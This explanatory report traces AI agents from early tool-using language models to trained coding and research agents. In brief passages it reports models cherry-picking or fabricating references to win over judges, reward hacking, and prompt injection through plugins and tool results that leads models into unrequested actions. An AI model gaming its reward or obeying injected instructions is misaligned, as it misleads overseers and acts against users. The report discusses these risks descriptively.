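# The growth of agentic AI: from tool-using language models to systems that carry out long tasks

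## What an AI agent is and how it works

An AI agent is a computer system in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it meets a goal or stops. The model is nearly always a large language model, a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use the same kind of model. Companies sell agents that write and repair software, compile reports, operate a web browser or deal with customers' requests. Agentic AI is the field and industry concerned with such systems. The basic design is simple, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe it in almost the same terms, but computer scientists have disagreed about what an "agent" is since at least the 1990s.

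### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own receives a text, called the prompt, writes a continuation in tokens (whole words or pieces of words), and stops. If someone asks it why a program crashes, it can guess from the code they pasted in, but it cannot open the other files, run the program or find out whether the guess was right. It also retains nothing from the exchange, so the next prompt must include any earlier conversation the model needs.

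A developer lets a model act by giving it tools. The prompt lists each tool's name, description and arguments, and the model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is structured text specifying what the surrounding software should run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model writes the tool's name, `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. Codex, not the model, then runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt with the same ID as the call.

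The software that does this is called the scaffold, or harness. In each pass through the loop, it sends the prompt to the model, runs any tool calls the model returns, and appends the results to the prompt for the next pass. The growing prompt also serves as the agent's memory. Bolin explains that Codex sends the full history with every request instead of relying on the server to store it, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds about *k*, then *n* steps send a total of roughly *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows only roughly linearly.

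The loop also needs a stopping rule, and it usually ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool call. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* also describes optional caps on the number of turns and on spending, but neither applies by default. The model therefore usually has to judge when the work is finished, and models are poor judges of that. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own output praised it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. A second model, instructed to be sceptical, did better after several rounds of tuning. This is one reason software became such a natural job for agents, since test suites can check the work without relying on the model's own judgment.

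Building an agent doesn't take much code. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* describes a 100-line Python scaffold for fixing reported software bugs, in which the model has a single tool, the command line.

### A bug fix, step by step

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one attempt at a task. Anthropic gives a short hypothetical example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`.

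| Turn | What the model sees | What it writes | What the scaffold runs | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | General instructions, the list of tools, the user's request | A tool call for the command `npm test` | The project's tests | Output with three failures |
| 2 | All of the above and the test output | Calls to read `auth.ts` and its test file | Both reads | The text of the two files |
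| 3 | All of the above and the two files | An edit to `auth.ts`, and a second call for `npm test` | The edit, then the tests | Three passes |
| 4 | Everything so far | A message to the user that the bug is fixed, with no tool call | Nothing | The loop ends |

At the start, the model didn't know which tests failed or what the code looked like. It found out by acting, and each action depended on the previous result. OpenJarvis' *mini_swe_agent*, the documentation of another small scaffold, gives rough figures for how much this helps. It reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) built from real bug reports, models solve about 30% of tasks when they must write the fix without reading files, running tests or retrying, and about 77% when they can do these things. The documentation doesn't explain how these numbers were obtained, so they support only the direction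 and rough size of the difference.

If a command crashes, the scaffold can return the error to the model as the tool's result. If a person or a rule forbids a call, the model receives a refusal instead. In either case, the model may try something else. A setting in the scaffold determines which calls need approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before each action that isn't on an approved list, approve file edits automatically, or run nearly everything without asking. Whoever deploys an agent therefore partly decides its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person approving or correcting its steps.

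### The context window

A prompt can easily hold four turns but may not hold four hundred, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. An agent can still fill a window of that size, because the tool list, every file it has opened and every page of test output stay in the prompt, and one long file can take thousands of tokens.

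Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes another problem, "context rot": as the window fills, models recall its contents less accurately, though some decline more gradually than others. It suggests two causes. First, a transformer, the network design behind these models, relates every token to every other. This makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, so a prompt a hundred times as long has ten thousand times as many pairs to keep track of. Second, models learn mostly from short texts, so they get less practice with long ones. Newer models cope better. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks. However, its window on the company's paid plans is 500,000 tokens, so tasks that long still require choosing what to carry over.

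The most common method is compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold has the model summarise the history, then continues from the summary. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unsolved bugs and drop redundant tool output, and the scaffold adds back the five files the agent opened most recently. Compaction can lose instructions from early in the conversation, so Anthropic tells developers to keep standing rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request.

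Agents can also write notes to a file and read them later. Notes help across sessions too, because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic told VentureBeat. When Claude played a Pokémon video game, it kept tallies over thousands of game steps and maps of the places it had explored. After its context was reset, it read these notes and continued playing. The scaffold can also start a sub-agent for a large subtask, which is a separate run with a fresh context window. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of one or two thousand.

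Each of these methods discards information before anyone knows whether a later step will need it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that avoids this by writing every event to a permanent log outside the context window, from which it can retrieve any part later. The log keeps the full trajectory, even though the model sees only part of it at any moment.

Scaffolds go out of date quickly because engineers build them around the weaknesses of a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the context window and restart from a hand-off file. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed. Yet a scaffold can still determine whether the product works. An Anthropic engineer gave Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request, for a program that makes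 video games, under two set-ups. Working alone, the model built a program whose games did not respond to the controls. With separate agents for planning, building and testing, the result was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. This was a single comparison, judged by the engineer who designed the scaffold, so it doesn't show how large the gain usually is. It does mean that an agent's test results depend on both the model and the scaffold.

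### Fixed workflows and agents

A system can call a language model many times without being an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows from agents by who chooses the steps. In a workflow, a programmer sets them in advance. For example, one call drafts marketing copy and the next translates it. An agent's model chooses the steps as it works, as in the bug fix above, where no programmer had written a rule to read those two files after the tests failed.

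Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their early errors can compound. Schluntz and Zhang also advise developers to use neither if a single call to a model is enough.

The line between workflows and agents is less clear in practice than in the definition. In one design, a central model divides up a task and hands the parts to other models. Schluntz and Zhang class this as a workflow, though by their own test the central model is choosing many of the steps. Commercial products also mix the two. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 products, 13 of which are business platforms where a customer typically lays out a fixed workflow and places agentic actions at points along it.

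### Where the word "agent" comes from

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed an already active field. Under their "weak" notion, an agent has four properties: it works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. One of their examples is the softbot, or software robot, which acts by issuing Unix commands such as `mv` and learns about its surroundings through commands such as `ls`. A language model with a command line works in much the same way.

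Many AI researchers of the time used "agent" in a stronger sense, to mean a system that its designers describe or build in terms of mental states. Belief-desire-intention systems implemented these states as explicit records of what the program treated as true, what it was meant to achieve and which plans it had committed to, and used those records to choose actions. Wooldridge and Jennings recognized that mental terms can be applied too widely. A light switch can be described as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description is useless because we already understand the switch. They thought mental terms were useful only for systems too complex to explain mechanically. Staufer and colleagues, who are more cautious still, use verbs like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without attributing human-like intentions.

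Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, contributed the third strand. In this field, an agent observes the state of an environment, acts on it, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Language-model agents adopted this cycle of observation and action, most visibly through the ReAct method of 2022, along with terms such as "environment" and "trajectory". They did not keep the explicit records of belief-desire-intention systems, which programmers could inspect. A language-model agent's plan, if it has one, is text in its context window, and most of its knowledge is in the model's learned parameters, where programmers cannot look it up. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) argue that this change explains why agents are spreading now and did not spread earlier. The 1990s had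 standards for communication between agents, and the consultancy Ovum forecast an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. But Petrova and colleagues argue that individual agents lacked the general-purpose reasoning that would have made connecting them worthwhile.

### What counts as an agent

Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Thirty years later, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He made the complaint in *Building effective agents*, a note on the Anthropic essay of the same name. By 2025 Anthropic had settled on a short definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model), and reported that the field was converging on it.

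Staufer and colleagues don't choose a definition, but they use a stricter rule to decide which products to list in the Index. A product must work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change its environment directly and adapt to new tasks. They set concrete thresholds for some of these criteria, such as at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and write access to a computer. The bug-fixing run above, with five tool calls and an edited file, meets both thresholds. A bot that could repair only that kind of bug would still fail on adaptability. For autonomy, they borrow a scale of five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A product must reach at least the second level to be listed. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary because these properties come in degrees, and the number of products counted as agents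 depends on where it is set.

Petrova and colleagues propose separating "agentic AI" from "AI agents", reserving "agentic AI" for highly autonomous teams of agents that solve problems collectively. But Schluntz and Zhang use "agentic systems" broadly, to include even fixed workflows, and Staufer and colleagues use "agentic AI systems" and "AI agents" for the same 30 products. The distinction is also hard to apply to working software. Claude Code starts a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call and receives its answer as an ordinary tool result, so under this proposal the same product would change category in the middle of a task.

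In this report, an AI agent is any system in which a model chooses its own next action in a loop, whether it works alone or passes parts of the job to other agents. Agentic AI is the field and industry around such systems. Some systems are more agentic than others, so an assistant that works unattended through the night is more agentic than one that makes three tool calls while its user watches.

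## Papers and first products, 2021 to 2023: language models begin to use tools

Researchers took about a year to arrive at the loop of action and result described above, and the public first encountered it half a year later. The papers of this period differ mainly in how a model learns that it needs a tool: by imitating people, from a separate router, from a few examples in the prompt, or from its own predictions.

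### Why models needed tools

In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at AI21 Labs, a company with its own large model, listed what language models lacked. A model's knowledge stops when its training stops, so it can't know today's exchange rate or today's date. It has no access to private records such as a company's list of clients. It is also bad at arithmetic. In the figures they cite, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit ones, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. They expected larger models to improve at arithmetic but never to become as dependable as a 1970s pocket calculator.

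OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a product announcement, adds that all a model can do unaided is "emit text".

### WebGPT: learning to browse from people

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to look things up before answering. They built a text-only browser with ten commands for actions such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the current page and a few other details, then wrote one command. It had no other memory of earlier steps. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

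GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly for questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Imitation was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copied, so the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which a person chose between two of the model's answers. The team used most of these to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest predicted score.

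Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The first comparison is more meaningful because the demonstrators worked to the same criteria as the judges, while many Reddit questions get only a few low-effort replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 alone but worse than people.

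The team also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each browsing session. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64 answers. Combining the two methods added little. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks became far more important after 2024.

Nakano and colleagues also noted that their training encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that would convince a judge. A model that could fill in web forms might even edit Wikipedia to create a reference, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for doing so. They rated the risk from WebGPT itself as very low because it could only search and follow existing links.

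### MRKL: sending questions to modules

WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations for a single tool. Karpas and colleagues designed MRKL (pronounced "miracle") so that tools could be added with less effort. It puts a small neural network called a router in front of modules such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database and a general language model. The router sends each question to the most suitable module, or to the language model if nothing else fits. A developer who adds a module has to retrain only the router.

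The hard part is turning ordinary language into the exact input that a module expects. For example, "I lost one ball" describes a subtraction but doesn't name the operation. To test this step, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns, and a rough measure of its size) to extract the arithmetic from a question and pass it to a calculator. Although they trained it only on single-digit problems, it got every addition right for numbers of up to nine digits, and at least 98% of multiplications.

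The calculator never made a mistake, so every remaining error came from the model misreading the question and giving the calculator the wrong calculation. Some changes of wording caused many of these errors. A model trained on numerals scored 16% on the same kind of question with the numbers written as words. A model trained on single operations scored 1% on questions like "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8".

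### SayCan: plans that a robot can carry out

A month before MRKL, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, a system that connected a language model to a robot. SayCan addressed a different weakness, which is that a language model may suggest something the robot can't do. For example, if someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the model may recommend a vacuum cleaner when the robot doesn't have one.

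SayCan restricts the model to a list of skills the robot has already learned, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill it computes two probabilities:

- *p*(*ℓ* | *i*), from the language model: how likely the description *ℓ* is as the next step for the instruction *i*.
- *p*(*c* | *s*, *ℓ*), from a network trained by reinforcement learning: how likely the robot is to complete that skill from its current state *s*, judging by its camera.

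The robot performs the skill with the highest product, *p*(*c* | *s*, *ℓ*) × *p*(*ℓ* | *i*). If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low score even if it sounds sensible. After each skill, the software adds the skill's description to the prompt and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

The team gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged that it chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the feasibility estimate, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The choice of language model mattered about as much. When the team replaced Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, with the smaller FLAN, correct plans fell to 70% and completed instructions to 61%. The robot's skills were the same with both models, so a better language model could improve a robot's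 performance without any change to those skills.

SayCan completed only 47% of long instructions, and most of the planning failures came from stopping too early, for instance after fetching one of two objects. It also had no direct way to detect that a step had failed. Its software added the step to the plan and continued, and its only new information about the kitchen came from the next round of feasibility estimates.

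### ReAct: thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added the results of a model's actions to its prompt and let the model reason about them. Earlier work had shown that models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. But a model that only reasons has nothing to check its memory against, and one that only acts, roughly as WebGPT did, writes no explicit plan.

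In ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes a thought, then an action, and receives the action's result, called an observation. Formally, if *A* is the set of available actions and *L* is the set of all possible text, the model chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. A thought is a choice from *L* that changes nothing outside the prompt but can influence later choices. The main experiments used PaLM without further training, prompting it with one to six hand-written example trajectories followed by the new task.

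They tested question answering on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. For fact-checking, they used Fever, a set of claims that Wikipedia may support, refute or not cover well enough to decide.

| Method, with PaLM unless stated | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
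| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Better of two ways to combine ReAct with repeated reasoning | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone and also worse than answering directly. The team read 200 trajectories to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of an article, so it caused some of the deficit. The combined methods did best because they could switch between ReAct and reasoning alone. For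 example, if ReAct found no answer within a few steps, the system fell back on a majority vote among 21 attempts at reasoning alone.

ReAct had a clearer advantage on interactive tasks. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding a mug and examining it under a lamp, and a single chore can take more than 50 steps. ReAct completed 71% of the games with the best of six sets of examples, and 57% on average. Actions alone completed 45%, and a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations per type of task completed 37%. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30% for actions alone and 60% for expert human shoppers.

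*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the source of the gains. It attributes them to the examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test tasks, and finds that mixing thoughts with actions contributed nothing. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, also affected performance. Yao and colleagues did write separate examples for each type of ALFWorld chore, so the resemblance was close. But their actions-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed and scored lower, which resemblance alone doesn't explain. The criticism also doesn't apply to the cycle of action and observation, which both kinds of prompt had.

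A smaller experiment in the ReAct paper suggested that fine-tuning could reduce the reliance on prompts. The team fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method tested on the 540-billion-parameter model.

### Toolformer: learning which calls help

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), developed mainly at Meta, introduced a way to train a language model to use tools without thousands of human examples. It treats a tool call as worth making if the result makes the text that follows easier for the model to predict. The researchers used a large collection of web text, five tools (a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system), and GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters.

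1. **Sample possible calls.** A prompt with a few hand-written examples asks the model to insert calls into a text. The software keeps the positions where the model gives a high probability to starting a call, and has it write several candidates at each. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, one candidate just before the number is the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?"
2. **Run them.** The software executes each call and records the result as text, here "6,853 km".
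3. **Filter them.** The software measures whether the result helps the model predict the next words, and discards the call if it doesn't help enough.
4. **Fine-tune.** The surviving calls and results go back into the original text, and the model trains on it.

The filter works as follows. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the tokens of the text, *i* the position of the call, and *z* some extra text placed in front. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the tokens from position *i* onwards, is

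*L*ᵢ(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), summed over *j* from *i* to *n*.

The weights *w* add up to one and fall to zero after five tokens, so the result has to be useful almost at once. *L*⁺ is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The software keeps the call only if

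*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the team set separately for each tool. Including the call without its result in *L*⁻ matters because the wording of a question can give away part of the answer. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means that the typical probability of the next five tokens, as a weighted geometric mean, rises by a factor of about 2.7.

The Nile question scored 2.08. A useless call that divided 85 by 23, in a sentence about 85 patients who made up 23% of a group, correctly scored lower, at −0.02. The filter also made mistakes. For a web page with the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search returned irrelevant facts about a 1971 hit single but still scored 0.92.

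Once trained, Toolformer could write a tool call in the middle of a sentence. The software then paused the model, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. On three sets of school-style maths problems, Toolformer scored 40%, 29% and 44%, while GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14%, 10% and 20%. With tool calls switched off, Toolformer scored 15%, 6% and 15%, so most of its lead came from the calculator. The comparison somewhat favours Toolformer, because this version of GPT-3 had no training in following instructions and received no worked examples. GPT-3 stayed ahead on three sets of general-knowledge questions, for example by 66% to 49% on TriviaQA. Schick and colleagues attributed this to the simple search engine and to the model's inability to rephrase a query that had failed.

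Toolformer couldn't use one tool's output as another's input because the software had generated each training call independently, so its training data had no examples of this. The team also allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer. Toolformer learned when to use a tool but couldn't respond to a result with another action, which ReAct could do with no training. It also needed a lot of text, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

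### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023 and named WebGPT as one of the inspirations for them. Twelve outside organisations, including Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable, had built the first plugins. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs. To add a plugin, a developer wrote a short file with one description for people and another for the model. ChatGPT added the model descriptions of the plugins a user had switched on to the prompt, so the model could use a new tool without new training. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, wrote that day that the feature could make many startups obsolete or launch many new ones.

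OpenAI limited its own two tools so that the browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the interpreter had no internet access. Testers who attacked the system before release found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or carry out prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. OpenAI has since discontinued plugins.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

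A week after the plugins announcement, on 30 March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's new GPT-4 model in a loop. The project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, presents the program as an experiment that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to achieve "whatever goal you set". According to Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, the program was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub by 3 April, and more than 33,000 users had starred it by 12 April.

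Reports from the time suggest why Auto-GPT spread so fast. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) stresses its convenience, since a job that took many prompts in ChatGPT needed a single request, after which the program questioned itself and explored the subject on its own. The technology site Motherboard, as quoted by Know Your Meme, wrote that Auto-GPT turned "an advanced auto-complete" into an independent agent that learned from its mistakes. In Fortune (2023), the investor Nathan Benaich saw an exciting opportunity but stressed that these were early days. ReAct had combined thoughts, actions and observations five months earlier, and Auto-GPT added a much stronger model and a program that people could try on their own goals.

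BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time and was even simpler. It kept a list of tasks, had a model answer the first one, then prompted the model to add new tasks and reorder the list. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes it as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Unless a developer added tools, the program treated the model's written answer as the completed work.

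Users soon found that Auto-GPT tended to get stuck in loops, make things up and run up large GPT-4 bills. Yao and colleagues had already described the same looping in ReAct. They suspected that it came from always picking the most probable next token, which makes a model likely to respond to similar situations in the same way. Open-ended goals probably made matters worse. ALFWorld signals when a chore is complete, but a program working on a market survey gets no signal that the survey is finished or that its second step went wrong, so Auto-GPT relied on GPT-4 to assess its own work. Even occasional errors add up on a long job, and small context windows meant that an agent could lose track of what it had already tried. As late as June 2023, the standard version of OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had room for only about 4,000 tokens.

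### Reflexion: learning from a failed attempt

About ten days before Auto-GPT's release, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a remedy for agents that get stuck. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the software puts that account in the prompt for the next attempt. The model's parameters don't change. In ALFWorld, an agent counted as stuck if it had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. In one example, an agent picked up a mug, went to the wrong desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote down which desk had the lamp, and succeeded on the second attempt.

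With up to 12 rounds of attempts and written reflections, a ReAct agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games, while the same agent without the reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The total includes every game solved at least once over repeated attempts, so it isn't comparable with ReAct's 71%. The method also depends on resetting the game after every failure, and some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. On WebShop the method brought no significant gain, and the team stopped after four rounds.

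The programming experiments show more clearly what made the method work. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. The model wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. On 50 harder exercises in another language, Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method solved 68%. The team then tested the method with one part removed at a time. Removing the written reflection brought the score back to 60%, and removing the tests lowered it to 52%, because the model kept editing code that was already correct. Self-criticism helped only when the model had test results to work from, and Auto-GPT, which worked towards whatever goal its user typed in, usually had none.

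### Function calling

OpenAI made tool calls a standard feature for developers on 13 June 2023. Until then, a developer typically described the desired format in the prompt and searched the model's reply for something that matched, with no guarantee that it was valid. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduces versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Asked about the weather in Boston, the model could return the name of a weather function with "Boston" as its argument, for the developer's program to run. In *OpenAI*, a note he wrote the same day, Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

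Function calling solved the formatting problem that had taken up much of the MRKL experiments, and it gave a commercial model the kind of judgment Toolformer had learned about when a call is worth making. But the results of a call could still be unsafe for the model to read. OpenAI acknowledged a working demonstration that text from a tool could instruct the model to take actions the user hadn't asked for. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and have the user confirm any step with consequences, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

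## Papers and products since 2024: models trained to carry out long tasks

In 2023, most of an agent's ability to act came from examples in the prompt, descriptions of tools and the loop that ran the model. Since then, developers have trained much of that ability into the model itself. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divide this history into prompting, then imitation of recorded examples (mainly 2023 and 2024), then reinforcement learning from 2024 on. They argue that imitation gave models too little practice at exploring and at recovering from errors. A recorded example shows what a competent worker did, but the model will make different mistakes and needs to learn what to do after them.

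### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

To train a model this way, a developer needs tasks, an environment in which the model can act, and a program that scores the outcome. For a bug fix, the environment is a copy of the project with the bug still in it, and the score might be 1 if the project's tests pass afterwards and 0 if they don't. The model attempts the same task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. Training then makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

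One common rule for doing this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*. Suppose the model makes several attempts at one task and attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ. The attempt's advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*,

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. An attempt therefore counts as good only in comparison with the model's other attempts at the same task. With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantages are as follows.

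| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

In its simplest form, the update changes the model's parameters to increase the sum of *A*ᵢ × log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to everything it wrote in attempt *i*. Text returned by tools doesn't count towards *p*ᵢ, since the model didn't write it. The full rule also limits how far a single update can move the model. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should go, and GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average.

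A rare success earns a large advantage, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. This makes long tasks inefficient to learn from when the model rarely succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. This probability is 90% when *p* is 0.25, but about 8% when *p* is 0.01. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already do some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

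Another difficulty is that every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent wastes 20 steps on the wrong file and then fixes the bug, the update reinforces the wasted steps too. This should average out over enough attempts, because useless steps also appear in failures, but longer tasks require more attempts. Hu and colleagues list this problem, known as credit assignment, as still unsolved for long chains of tool calls.

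All of this favours work that a program can check. A test suite can score thousands of attempts at a bug fix without anyone reading the code, and a proof checker can do the same for mathematics. No equivalent exists for a market survey. A developer can train a second model to score surveys as a person would, but as the WebGPT team noticed in 2021, a model can learn to score well with the second model instead of doing the job well. Tests have a similar weakness, reward hacking, in which a model earns the score in a way the designers did not intend.

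Published research concentrated on tasks whose results could be checked automatically. TechTalks' *The evolution of LLM tool-use from API calls to agentic applications* starts with CodeAct (February 2024), in which the model acted by writing Python, and whether the code ran successfully served as a training signal. In August, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used a proof verifier to supply the reward. DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, showed how far a model could improve with rewards such as passing unit tests, and in March Search-R1 applied reinforcement learning to a model that alternated between reasoning and web searches. Hu and colleagues report that this produced better searching than imitation alone. They also describe ReTool, which learned from feedback on the outcome when to call a tool and when to rely on what the model already knew. Toolformer had learned something similar from whether a tool's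 result helped predict the next few words.

### From SWE-agent to Codex

The first coding agents of 2024 still depended on the older approach. Cognition, a startup, announced Devin on 12 March 2024 as the first "AI software engineer", with its own command line, code editor and browser. A few weeks later, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which used GPT-4 without further training. They designed commands for a model to use, including a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors.

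On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a public test of "computer use", an ability that came partly from training. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at screenshots and replied with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, which a scaffold carried out. Agents could now, in principle, operate any program with a visual interface, including the many that other software cannot call directly. Anthropic had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others. It warned that the feature was slow and often made mistakes.

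OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. It did similar work in a web browser, using a model trained with reinforcement learning, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Ten days later, OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. This is much the same job as WebGPT's. In 2021, reinforcement learning had added little to WebGPT beyond the gains from picking the best of many answers, but OpenAI trained Deep Research on browsing and programming tasks with the same reinforcement learning methods it used for its reasoning models.

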